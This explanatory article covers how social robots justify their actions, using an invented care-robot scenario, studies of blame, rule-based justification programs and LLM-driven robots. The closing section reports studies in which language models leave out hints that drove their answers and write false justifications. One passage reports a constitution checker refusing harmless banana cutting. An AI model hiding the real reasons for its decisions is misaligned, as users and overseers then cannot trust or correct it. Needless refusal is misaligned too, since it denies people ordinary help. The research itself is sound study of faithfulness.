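# Moral appeals and self-justification by social robots

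## What counts as a robot giving a moral reason

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Social robots are used, sometimes only on trial, in care homes, hospitals, schools and shops, where they remind people to take medicine, guide visitors or keep someone company. Those that can talk can also talk about right and wrong, for example by defending something they did, refusing an order because it would hurt someone, scolding a person, or pleading on their own behalf. Psychologists, roboticists and philosophers study this kind of speech in the field of human-robot interaction.

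A robot gives a moral reason when it cites a norm or value as relevant to what somebody did or ought to do. A norm is a shared rule about what one must, may or must not do. Voiklis and Malle write in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* that people who treat an instruction as a norm take into account that enough of their community follows it and demands that others follow it. A robot has not given a moral reason if it cites a rule that nobody else in the building recognises, though it has told its listener something about its programming.

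### A care robot at the bedroom door

An invented case illustrates the distinctions. A care robot does the night round in a residential home. One resident has told the staff that nobody may enter her bedroom without permission. Her heart medicine is due at nine, the only nurse on duty is busy with an emergency, and she doesn't answer when the robot knocks. It goes in and wakes her. She is angry and wants to know what it is doing there.

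The robot was in a norm conflict, where every available action breaks some norm. It broke the rule about her room by going in, but waiting in the corridor would have broken the rule that medicine arrives on time. Here is what it might say to her, and to other people that night.

| Statement | What the speaker does | Sample from the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | States why it acted, whether or not the reason makes the act right | "I came in because my schedule lists a delivery to this room at nine." |
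| Justification | Gives an explanation that also names the norm or value the act upheld | "I came in because a missed dose could harm your heart, and your safety comes before asking permission." |
| Excuse | Admits the act was wrong but denies full responsibility | "I should not have come in, but my sensor showed the room as empty." |
| Apology | Admits the wrong and expresses regret | "I am sorry. I came in without your permission, and that was wrong." |
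| Refusal (command rejection) | Declines an instruction, with or without a reason | "I will not record the dose as taken, because the nurse relies on that record." |
| Advice | Recommends a course of action | "You ought to tell the nurse before you skip a dose, since she answers for it." |
| Rebuke | Tells a person that they did, or asked for, something wrong | To a carer: "You promised her privacy and then sent me in. That was wrong." |
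| Plea | Asks for something on its own behalf | "Please do not switch me off for this. I was trying to help." |

Explanations and justifications are harder to tell apart than the samples suggest. If the robot had said only that her heart medicine was due, most listeners would have heard a defence, because they know why heart medicine matters and would have supplied the norm themselves. A norm is much harder to infer from a schedule entry. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, all things considered, while someone who excuses an act admits that it was wrong but denies full responsibility. Neither an apology nor a refusal has to include a reason.

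Advice, rebukes and pleas are moral appeals, which are attempts to change what the listener does next by giving a moral reason or arousing a moral emotion. The plea in the table relies mostly on pity. A refusal is also an appeal if the reason given for it might persuade the other person to withdraw the order.

### Where a justification enters blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle gives the most detailed account of the judgments behind anger like the resident's. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) separates four that people often treat as one. The resident may judge that it was bad that she woke up (an evaluation), that robots may not enter bedrooms uninvited (a norm judgment), that this robot acted wrongly (a wrongness judgment, which people mostly keep for intentional acts), and that it deserves a certain amount of blame. Blame draws on the most information, which people usually seek in a regular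 order.

The sequence begins with a norm violation, in which something enters the resident's room without permission. She then looks for the cause. If a draught had blown the door open, there would be nobody to blame, but the robot opened it. Next she considers whether the robot intended to enter her room or mistook it for the storeroom next door.

If she decides that the robot entered on purpose, she considers its reasons, so a justification becomes relevant. If she decides that it entered by mistake, she considers preventability, meaning whether the robot could have avoided the mistake, by foreseeing it or by physically doing something else, and whether it had an obligation to. She would blame the robot less if its floor plan was wrong, and more if its camera had clearly recorded the door number. The excuse about the faulty sensor matters at this stage because it concerns what the robot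 could have known.

In a justification, the speaker concedes the violation, the cause and the intention, and asks the listener to reconsider the reasons. Malle's example is a father who hurts his daughter because he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. He argues that a justification lowers other people's blame only if the community finds it acceptable, meaning that it upholds important norms or at least has credible good consequences for others. A bad reason can make things worse. If the care robot said, "I came in because waiting in the corridor drains my battery," people would probably blame it more than if it had said nothing.

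Malle also reports that people revise their blame within about two and a half seconds of hearing relevant new information, so a reason given after their initial anger could still change their judgment. The psychologist Mark Alicke is more pessimistic. In his model, a quick negative reaction biases the listener's view of cause and motive, so a justification would reach someone who has already partly made up their mind. Malle considers the evidence for that model mostly indirect, though he accepts that motives and prejudice can distort blame at several points in the process.

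Voiklis and Malle describe blame as a negotiation in which one person accuses, the other justifies or shows remorse, and the first may forgive. They add that people use gaze and facial cues to judge whether a justification is honest. When a robot offers a justification, its designer has chosen those cues.

### Whether people blame robots

Malle worked out this account for human wrongdoers, and the resident might regard the robot as just a faulty appliance. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first direct comparison of how people judge a human and a robot, in two online experiments with 316 participants. The experiments used a version of the trolley problem in which either a repairman or an advanced repair robot sees four miners on a train without brakes that is heading for a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail would save the four but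 kill one miner working there. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the man when it did not. They blamed the man more for throwing the switch than for doing nothing.

Later experiments put numbers on the difference. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings of the agent to the story, and Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, took it to Japan. Participants marked blame on a slider that ran from none to the most possible. These are the average ratings:

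| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first (US, mechanical-looking robot, neutral wording) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third (US, mechanical-looking robot) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

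In all four rows, blame for doing nothing, relative to blame for acting, is higher for the robot than for the human. The common summary that people blame robots more for inaction and humans more for action fits only the first two rows. In the Japanese and joint experiments, participants blamed both agents more for acting, and they blamed the robot and the human differently only when the agent did nothing.

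Even that effect is modest. It disappeared when Malle and Scheutz changed the wording from switching the train onto the side rail to directing it "toward the single miner". It also disappeared when participants saw drawings of a humanoid robot, which they blamed in much the same pattern as the man. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the effect. In the joint experiment of Komatsu and colleagues, the pattern did not differ significantly between the two countries, but it was not statistically significant in the US sample alone. They cite an average effect size of 0.25 across US studies with more than 3,000 participants, which is conventionally considered small.

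The two countries did differ in other ways. In the joint experiment, 50.6% of Japanese participants thought it permissible for the robot to intervene, compared with 39.7% for the human. Americans made almost no distinction, with 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Japanese participants were also more willing to judge a robot at all. Some people in every experiment wrote that a robot cannot deserve blame because it has no moral compass or only follows its program. In the joint experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans who read about a robot gave this kind of answer.

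Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine themselves in the man's place and see why he might be unable to kill someone, but struggle to do the same for a machine. If that is right, people supply a justification for a human in a dilemma without hearing one, but a robot would have to state its own. Experiments on robots' justifications provide evidence on whether stating one helps.

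Results vary in studies that don't use the mine scenario. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot that caused harm less than they blamed human individuals or groups and, oddly, less than they blamed a robot that did no harm. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on the norm violation, whether the violator was a person or an autonomous machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the US, Japan and Germany, calls the evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context.

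Nursing is the context closest to the care robot's. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine, even when its causes and consequences are identical. They accept disobedience from both human and machine nurses when an order might violate the patient's autonomy. Bringing medicine to a sleeping woman is very different from forcing it on her, but the first finding suggests that "it was for your health" may carry less weight from a robot than from a nurse.

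In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave the mine story to 1,002 US adults and asked whether the switch was permissible. The share who said yes was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot, but it dropped to 61.8% when the story mentioned that company engineers had programmed the robot. They did not measure blame, so their result does not contradict the earlier difference. It does mean that people's judgment of a robot's act depends partly on whether they have its makers in mind.

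### Stories, videos and hidden operators

Nearly all of these findings come from written stories because, as Malle and Scheutz point out, nobody can stage a live experiment in which miners die. Stories also let researchers change a single fact, such as who holds the switch, and keep the rest of the text identical for hundreds of readers. But readers have to imagine the robot, and a single drawing was enough to change what they thought of it. Small changes in wording also matter. In the seven story experiments of *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), readers held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when the text described it in mental terms, as if it had thoughts and aims.

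Video suits questions about delivery because it fixes the robot's body, voice and timing, so every participant reacts to the same machine. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) used online video to study whether people would blame or punish a robot that admits its wrongdoing, and whether it mattered if the robot showed emotion. But the viewer of a recording is usually a bystander, whereas the resident was directly affected when the care robot opened their door.

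In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The robot addresses each participant in person, so researchers can record what she does, such as obeying, hesitating or walking out, as well as what she reports. Such a study can show how people treat a robot they think is acting by itself, but it is not evidence that a machine could have chosen the robot's words, because a person chose them. Samples tend to be small and meetings short. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most evidence on moral influence by machines comes from one-off laboratory encounters, so this evidence tells us little about a resident who meets the same robot every night for a year.

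Until recently, researchers normally wrote the robot's lines in advance. Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text to generate language, now compose a robot's speech during the conversation and sometimes plan its actions too. A robot with an LLM can answer an objection that nobody anticipated. It can also give different reasons on different days, which makes experiments harder to control and results from scripted robots harder to apply to robots with LLMs.

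### Treating a robot as a moral agent

A blame rating measures something about the person who gives it. Komatsu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that blaming an agent for an intentional act presupposes that the agent can weigh conflicting reasons and make an autonomous, justified choice. They wrote that robots had elements of these capacities, but not the full set. Fluent speech about competing duties has since become easy to generate, but it does not establish whether the robot weighs those duties.

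People's willingness or refusal to blame a robot can't settle whether it is a moral agent. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* notes that humanoid robots lack actual intentionality, but emotional and contextual cues lead people to perceive it. People may then hold a robot responsible when no human has properly answered for the harm. However, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* observes that people often refuse to treat an AI system as a true moral agent and blame its designers instead.

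The resident can judge the robot's reason separately from its standing. Whether a missed dose could harm her heart doesn't depend on who tells her, so she can accept the danger as a good reason for opening the door even if she thinks the robot is incapable of guilt. But she can't tell from the robot's statement alone whether that danger had anything to do with why it came in.

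## How a robot works out a justification for its decision

The most direct way to link a robot's stated reasons to its behaviour is to generate both from the same rules. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) describe a program that does this in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*. It takes a list of norms, finds the behaviour that violates them least, and answers questions about that behaviour by comparing it with what the robot could have done instead. Robots that run on large language models usually produce their reasons differently, and in some of them the system that generates speech is separate from the one that controls movement.

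### From rules to an answer

Kasenberg and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. It adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "in the next step" (X) and "until" (U) to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but has enough money for only one of them. It could walk out without paying, except that it has this rule:

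⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

Under the first rule, the robot must never leave the store while holding an object o that it has not bought. A second rule, ⟨o⟩. F(leave ∧ holding(o)), requires it to leave eventually while holding every object. The angle brackets make the program count violations separately for each object, so stealing two things is twice as bad as stealing one.

Each rule has a weight and a priority. For rules that share a priority, the program multiplies each rule's number of violations by its weight, adds up the results and looks for the behaviour with the lowest total. No amount of compliance with lower-priority rules can make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch on the shelf.

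When someone asks why, the program first checks the premise of the question. The robot answers "Why didn't you buy anything?" by saying that it bought the glasses. If nothing it could have done would have made a difference, it says that the alternative was impossible. Otherwise, the program constructs a counterfactual, a course of action in which what the person asked about doesn't happen, and compares its rule violations with those of the robot's actual choice. Asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules." In response to follow-up questions, it says that it would have bought the watch and stolen the glasses, and that this is worse than going home without the watch. If asked, it also acknowledges that buying the watch instead of the glasses would have been just as good.

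In the last step, the program translates the formula into English. It moves any "not" to the front of the formula and picks a main verb, preferably something the robot does. It then attaches the other conditions with "which" and "while", drops "eventually" because people take it for granted, and puts the resulting clause into a sentence template. The formula above becomes a rule against leaving the store "while holding anything which I have not bought".

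### The care robot's sums

The same method works for the care robot at the bedroom door. Suppose that its designers give "do not enter without permission" a weight of 2 and "deliver medicine on time" a weight of 5, with equal priority. The cost of any behaviour is then:

2 × (rooms entered without permission) + 5 × (doses delivered late)

Entering gives a weighted violation total of 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2, and waiting in the corridor gives 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, so the robot enters. When the resident asks why it came in without permission, the program considers the alternative in which it stayed outside, calculates that the total would have been 3 higher, and produces something like "I could have avoided entering your room without permission, but that would have broken more important rules." This is only an explanation, because it doesn't name the norm that waiting would have broken. If she asks how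 waiting would have been worse, the program gives the justification: "Not delivering your medicine on time is worse than entering your room without permission."

Raising the first weight flips the decision.

| Weight on permission | Weight on medicine | Cost of entering | Cost of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Enters |
| 4.9 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 | Enters |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
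| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Waits |

If the permission rule had a weight of 6, the robot would stay outside and tell the nurse, just as firmly, that entering without permission is worse than delivering medicine late. The number of violations also matters. If the robot had to pass through two other private bedrooms to reach the resident's bed, the three violations would have a combined weight of 6 even at the original weights, and the robot would wait. If the permission rule had a higher priority than the medicine rule, the robot would wait whatever the weight of the medicine rule.

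The weak point is the weights and priorities, which Kasenberg and colleagues take as given. Nobody has established that a late dose is two and a half times as bad as an uninvited visit. The resident can't detect this problem from the robot's wording, which is the same whether the permission rule weighs 2 or 4.9, although at 4.9 a tiny adjustment would have kept the robot out of her room. Malle argues that a justification lowers blame only if the community accepts it. A correct calculation won't make the home's residents accept a justification if they would have chosen other weights.

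The program also doesn't represent why a rule exists. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), on machines that decline instructions, requires a justification to show why another decision would not have been possible. A machine that objects on normative grounds should also refer to the reasons the norms exist. Counterfactuals partly meet the first requirement. But nothing in the weighted list represents what a missed dose does to a heart, so the care robot can't say "a missed dose could harm your heart" unless somebody writes a rule about harm.

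Missing rules and missing actions cause failures that are harder to notice. If nobody listed "ring the nurse's phone" among the robot's actions, the program will report that it was impossible to respect both norms. This follows from the actions in its model, but the robot could in fact have respected both by phoning. If nobody wrote a rule about frightening people who are asleep, the program will not factor the fright into the decision to enter or include it in the answer.

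Users can fill some gaps by talking to the robot. In the companion paper *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), Kasenberg's team let people add a norm with "you must", remove one with "you don't have to", or try out a change with "suppose". New norms automatically take priority over older ones, so a visitor who told the care robot never to enter a bedroom could override the medicine rule in one sentence. To guard against malicious changes, the team suggests accepting removals only from trusted users or making some moral norms permanent. A later system, SocialBot, lets people add exceptions to norms they stated earlier. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), SocialBot answered every preference question correctly in a test covering every kind of norm conflict its logic can express.

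Both systems still need someone to state the norms in a form the logic can handle. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses legal rules to constrain a robot's motion planner, describes a related difficulty in which one abstract conclusion can correspond to many constraints on movement. For example, someone has to decide whether a robot that opens the door and speaks from the threshold has "entered" before the planner can count violations.

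The original method is also slow. In a poster for their 2020 follow-up, *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner impractical for nontrivial domains and note that it assumes perfect knowledge of what each action will do. In practice, outcomes can be uncertain. For example, a dose that arrives ten minutes late may do no harm or a great deal. The robot would then have to compare ranges of possible outcomes, and a single counterfactual would no longer be enough to justify its decision.

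### Whether people can follow the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their program's output on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five transcripts of conversations with the shopping robot, in one of three versions. One group read the program's actual output. Another read vague replies the researchers had written by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible." The third read the program's content with the formulas left almost untranslated, in phrases like "always not leave the store and holding the glasses".

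Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The program's output scored higher than both alternatives on the first two ratings. On trust, it scored higher than the untranslated version (p = .004), but its advantage over the vague replies was not quite statistically significant (p = .060), although the paper counts its hypothesis about trust as confirmed.

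The untranslated version shows that a complete and accurate reason is of little use if people cannot read it. It contained the same rules and comparisons as the successful version, yet it did no better than the vague replies on any of the three ratings. However, the ratings measure only whether people felt they understood. The shop also has only two rules and two objects, whereas an honest answer from a care robot with fifty rules could run to a page.

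One remedy is for the robot to explain fewer actions and give less detail. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) covers home robots whose software explicitly records their beliefs and intentions. After a user study, it recommends that such robots explain only surprising actions and mention only the key factors in the situation. The robot checks whether its next action normally follows the previous one. If not, it explains the action and adds the new sequence to its list of normal ones. A care robot would therefore explain its first night-time entry but not later ones. That would suit the nurse better than a resident who missed the first explanation, and the paper acknowledges that people in the same house know different things.

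### Explaining by ethical principle

Another approach uses a general ethical theory instead of ranking rules. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) give every action and every resulting fact a positive, negative or zero moral value. Their program checks a plan against one of three principles. Deontology, in their version, permits a plan if it contains no inherently bad action. The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if its actions caused none of the bad facts that hold at the end. Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable outcome has a higher total value.

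In the trolley problem they assign −5 to five deaths and +5 to those people's survival, −1 to one death and +1 to that person's survival, and zero to both pulling the lever and doing nothing. Pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives −5 + 1 = −4. For the care robot, suppose that entering uninvited is an inherently bad action, the breach of privacy it causes has a value of −2, and a missed dose, which happens anyway if the robot does nothing, has a value of −5. The principles then give these verdicts:

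| Principle | Permits pulling the lever | Permits leaving the lever | Permits entering the bedroom | Permits waiting outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do no harm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Pulling the lever is permissible under deontology here because Krarup and colleagues gave that action a value of zero. If they had given it a negative value, it would be impermissible. So this method has its own version of the problem of arbitrary weights, and the words "inherently bad" obscure the fact that a designer chose the value.

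The program produces two kinds of explanation. A non-contrastive explanation gives the verdict on a single plan and the facts that determine it. For instance, if a plan contains two bad actions, either is enough to rule it out, but the program can list both because a person repairing the plan has to avoid both.

For a contrastive explanation, the user asks a question of the form "Why A rather than B?" and chooses a principle. The program adds B to the planner's requirements and looks for a plan that contains B and satisfies the principle. If there isn't one, it drops the principle, plans for B anyway, and reports what makes B impermissible. Under do-no-harm, the care robot could tell the nurse that waiting was permissible because it would not cause the missed dose, whereas entering was impermissible because it would cause the breach of privacy.

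Because the user picks the principle, the same question can get opposing answers. In the paper's example, a railway conductor asks why the system didn't pull the lever, and the system answers that pulling it would cause a death. When he asks again under utilitarianism, it answers that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. Switching principles is a good way to explore a dilemma, but only the principle the system actually planned with can explain why it acted as it did.

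Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Everyone read the trolley problem and then a robot's judgment of what a man beside the lever may do. The judgment came with a reason based on one of the three principles, in either contrastive or non-contrastive form. Participants then read a second case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge, and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

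People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other reasons. The comparison with the deontological reason is especially informative because both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible, so their different predictions must have come from the reasons. This is stronger evidence of understanding than Kasenberg's ratings, because participants had to apply the reason to a new case.

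Making the explanations contrastive helped little, if at all. The contrastive versions tended to have larger effects, but the differences were not statistically significant (the lowest p-values were .065 and .07), even though the paper's introduction describes contrastive explanations as more effective in some circumstances. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people fill in the alternative for themselves. That is easy with two options but may be harder in a care home, where a robot could also have knocked again or fetched someone. The study also had no group that saw a verdict without a reason, so it can't show how much better a reason is than none. Because the robot was judging a man's choice, the results apply to its advice, not to a defence of its own conduct.

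### Reasons from language models

A language model can produce a fluent moral reason without any formula, weight or principle written in advance. How that reason relates to the robot's action depends on how the designers connected the model to the rest of the robot.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a robot system with two models. One, the orchestrator, talks with the user, plans the task and breaks it into steps. It sends each step as a plain-language instruction to the other, an action model, which converts words and camera images into movement. Before it moves, the action model can write "thinking traces", such as a note to move the gripper to the left. These notes become part of its input, so they can affect the movement that follows.

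The models Google released in July 2026 keep this division of labour. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that chats with people, plans, and leaves movement to an action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the robot can explain its approach while it acts.

In a care robot of this kind, the orchestrator would both choose to enter the bedroom and tell the resident why, while the action model opened the door. The orchestrator could describe its plan accurately but be wrong about what happened. When the Gemini Robotics team tested the 2025 system on long tasks, it failed 22% of the time. Bad plans accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and misjudging when a step was complete for the remaining 4. A robot that made this last error might tell a nurse that it had delivered a pill still sitting on its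 tray. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a new safety benchmark that covers refusing unsafe actions, predicting whether a task is possible and asking a human for help, but it does not list giving accurate reasons.

Other systems use a single model to make the decision and give the reason. Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, had 66 students, in 24 groups, divide the rooms and rent of a shared flat with two robots present. At every turn, one LLM decided whether a robot should speak, chose which one, wrote its line and logged an explanation. Of the 610 explanations the researchers sorted, the largest category, with 202, concerned moving the discussion towards agreement. Another 44 cited fairness or equity in the price of the rooms, a modest kind of moral reason.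 Spitale and colleagues avoid calling any of this text "reasoning" because they do not claim access to the model's internal decision process.

Written rules have returned as "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a constitution at the start of a model's prompt, then show the model a scene and an instruction and ask whether the instruction violates the constitution. When the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, the model answered that this was a violation, explained that an unattended stove is a fire hazard, proposed turning it off first and cited the rule. This is close to the justification the care robot's resident might want, because it gives both the norm and its purpose.

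One model can propose an action and another can check it against the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a separate "safety brain" that would approve or block the main model's instructions before they reached the robot's body, though they built only the checking step. In such a design, the checker's reason justifies its decision to approve or block the action, but doesn't explain why the main model proposed leaving the kitchen.

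Constitutions avoid numerical weights, but their rules can still conflict. One constitution that Sermanet and colleagues generated from images tells the robot to "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans", respect people's privacy, and obtain consent before performing any action. At the resident's door, a model could cite the first rule to justify going in or the other two to justify staying out. The word "prioritize" favours going in, but only if the model treats a late dose as a matter of safety. A model can also apply rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the checker objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues accept that rules will never cover every case and that a model needs common sense to interpret them.

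The rules helped most when a hostile prompt told the model to treat good as bad. Without that prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgments of whether an instruction was undesirable 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 87.7% with the best one. With the hostile prompt, agreement rose from 33.6% to 80.9%, although the comparison somewhat disadvantages the model without a constitution because it had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution runs to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A resident could look up the rule that a robot cites, but she could hardly check whether the robot had left out a more relevant one.

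Some designs use the language model only for the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a structured store of knowledge about the robot's plans determines what the explanation contains, and an LLM makes it read naturally. This keeps the content close to the plan, provided that the LLM does not change the meaning when it rewords the explanation. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) gives the language system more freedom by having it generate explanations of the robot's movements from camera images and the robot's planned path. A path can show that the robot will go around a chair, but not whether it will do so to protect the chair, the person in it or its own wheels.

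The table shows where the choice and the sentence come from in each system.

| System | What chooses the action | What produces the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | A planner that minimises the cost of rule violations | Sentence templates, from the same rules and costs |
| Krarup and colleagues | A planner, optionally restricted to one ethical principle | An explanation generator, from the facts that settle permissibility |
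| *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* | A planner | A knowledge store for the content, an LLM for the wording |
| *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | An orchestrator for the steps, an action model for the movements | The orchestrator in conversation, the action model in its thinking traces |
| Spitale and colleagues | One LLM | The same LLM, in a log |
| Sermanet and colleagues (proposed design) | A main model, subject to a checker's approval | The checker, about its own verdict |
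| *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* | The robot's navigation system | A language system, from images and the predicted path |

Even when the same model makes the decision and justifies it, the order of the two steps can affect the justification. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of LLMs 640 trolley-style dilemmas about a self-driving car. The models had to reason before deciding in one condition and give a reason after deciding in the other. The researchers scored the reasons from −1, if all of them appealed to duties or rights, to +1, if all appealed to outcomes. The average was 0.05 when the reasoning came first and 0.23 when it came afterwards.

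Models that reasoned first were also more likely to save the larger group, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always doing so, against 0.64 for models that decided first. Their reasons were more closely related to their choices. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that must decide at once relies on patterns from its training, such as associations with people's age or status, and then defends the choice by its outcome. They posed the dilemmas only as text and could not establish what caused the choices, which would require experiments that interfere with the reasoning. Still, a care robot that writes "your safety comes before asking permission" only after the resident complains is deciding first and reasoning afterwards, the order that produced the weaker link between reasons and choices in the study.

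## Whether the reason a robot gives is the real one

The moral reason a robot gives can mislead listeners in several ways. It may be false, it may be true but have played no part in the decision, or its wording may suggest a feeling or concern that the robot doesn't have.

The care robot can show how these come apart. Suppose that the resident's doctor had moved her dose to ten o'clock and nobody had updated the schedule. Suppose also that the robot enters any room on its schedule and has no information about what the medicines do. When the resident asks why it came in, it might give any of these answers:

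| Answer | Is it true? | Did it cause the decision? | Does it imply a mental state the robot lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A missed dose could harm your heart." | Yes | No | No |
| "Your dose was due at nine." | No | Yes, the robot acted on that entry | No |
| "My schedule listed your dose for nine." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "My schedule listed your dose for nine, and I was worried about you." | Only the part about the schedule | Only the part about the schedule | Yes |

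The answer about her heart is probably the most persuasive, but it has the least to do with what happened. She could confirm with her doctor that it is correct and still be wrong about what the robot will do tomorrow, because the robot would still come in if the doctor replaced the heart medicine with a vitamin pill.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. A faithful explanation can still be a bad defence of the decision, as when a robot truthfully says it came in to save its battery.

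### Changing a factor and checking the answer

Nobody can yet reliably read a language model's reasons from its internal calculations, so researchers mostly test the faithfulness of its explanations from its outputs. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with an added factor that should make no difference. If the answer changes to match that factor, they check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

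The care robot's makers could use simulation to test whether the reason it gives is the real one. They would start with a scene in which the robot waits in the corridor, then add a note to its records saying that the head nurse thinks robots should always go in. If the robot now goes in and tells the resident only about her heart, its explanation has left out the note that changed its behavior.

Most of this research concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put hints in test questions. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for picking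 wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. The faithfulness rate is

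(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers) = 7,161 ÷ 10,276 ≈ 69.7%

Results for individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size hardly predicted them. They also varied a good deal with the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The care-home equivalents are invented.

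| Hint in the question | Care-home equivalent | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | The log shows that the robot went in last night | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | The head nurse thinks it should go in | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains this answer | A hidden field in the schedule reads "enter" | 69.9% | 60.4% |
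| The automatic grader expects this answer | The company scores robots on punctual doses | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | The robot has read a private medical file | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how much the results depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. The phrase search accepted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can mention an expert's opinion, then argue for the same answer on other grounds without stating that the opinion determined its answer.

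DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage for "how honest models are" would therefore mean very little. The lower rates for social pressure, by Claude's judgment, are more useful, because a social robot hears opinions from staff, relatives and residents all day.

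Young also compared the private reasoning with the answer shown to users, using a rougher keyword count. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, and for Qwen3.5-27B they were 99.3% and 79.9%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which may be too strong, since the models were told to select one option and a short answer has little room to explain how it was reached. But the resident hears only the answer. A robot could have a fairly faithful record of its reasoning in memory and still give her an account that leaves out the deciding factor.

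### Leaving a factor out and making one up

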